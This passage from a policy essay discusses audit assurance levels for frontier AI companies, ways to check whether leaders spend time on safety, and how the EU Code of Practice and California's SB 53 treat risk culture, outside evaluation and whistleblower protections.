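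Companies already let outsiders test particular models, but "audit" can mean anything from an afternoon's interview to months of unrestricted access. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from AAL-1, where auditors examine a system for a limited time, to AAL-4, where they continuously verify the company's claims using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

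The level of the audit would matter a great deal when checking how leaders spend their time. In a short audit, auditors might see a calendar that the company had selected or tidied, and meet employees it had chosen. With deeper access, they could compare the calendar with minutes, messages and decisions. They could also pick employees at random from the staff list and interview them confidentially. This would remove most of the selection problem that makes resignation letters hard to interpret.

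Auditors who can read the minutes of a release meeting can find out whether the chief executive listened to the safety team, so measuring the executive's hours would be a strange use of their access. If they did measure them, they could publish the share of the week spent on safety without publishing the calendar. This would protect negotiations and security meetings, and every company's figure could follow the same definition.

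Financial auditors have approved the accounts of companies that were about to collapse, often while those companies were paying them. Culture is harder to audit than accounts because there is no agreed figure to check. An audit that only checked for policies and training sessions would reward the ceremonial compliance that Meyer and Rowan described in 1977.

### What the rules require

Two sets of rules already call for large developers to report on some of these matters. Companies can voluntarily use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding on large developers.

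| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk culture | Companies promote a "healthy risk culture"; possible signs include tone from the top, freedom to challenge decisions and anonymous staff surveys | No general duty, but companies must have an anonymous channel for staff concerns |
| Responsibility | Companies assign oversight, management, monitoring and internal assurance of serious risks, and provide enough people, money and computing power | Companies publish the internal governance practices that ensure they follow their safety framework |
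| Outside checks | Independent evaluators normally assess models, with some exceptions | Companies disclose how they use outside evaluators, but needn't have an independent audit |
| Leaders' hours | Not required | Not required |

The European code goes further on culture, but its signs of a healthy culture are only examples, and companies don't have to show all of them. Its example of leaders setting the tone is clearly explaining the safety framework to staff, which a chief executive could do in one meeting. The anonymous surveys would be much more informative, though the code doesn't require companies to publish the results.

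SB 53 is more specific about employees who report dangers. It protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths because its developer has lost control of it. The protection covers reports of serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The law also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so it might not help someone in Korbak's position, although other employment laws could.

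From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from protected employees. This could eventually provide a better record than newspaper essays, but a rise in reports might mean either that companies had become more dangerous or that staff had become less afraid to report.

Neither set of rules would reveal how much of the week a founder or chief executive spends on safety. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to share the concerns staff raise through the anonymous channel, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but a chief executive could comply by reading a short summary each time.
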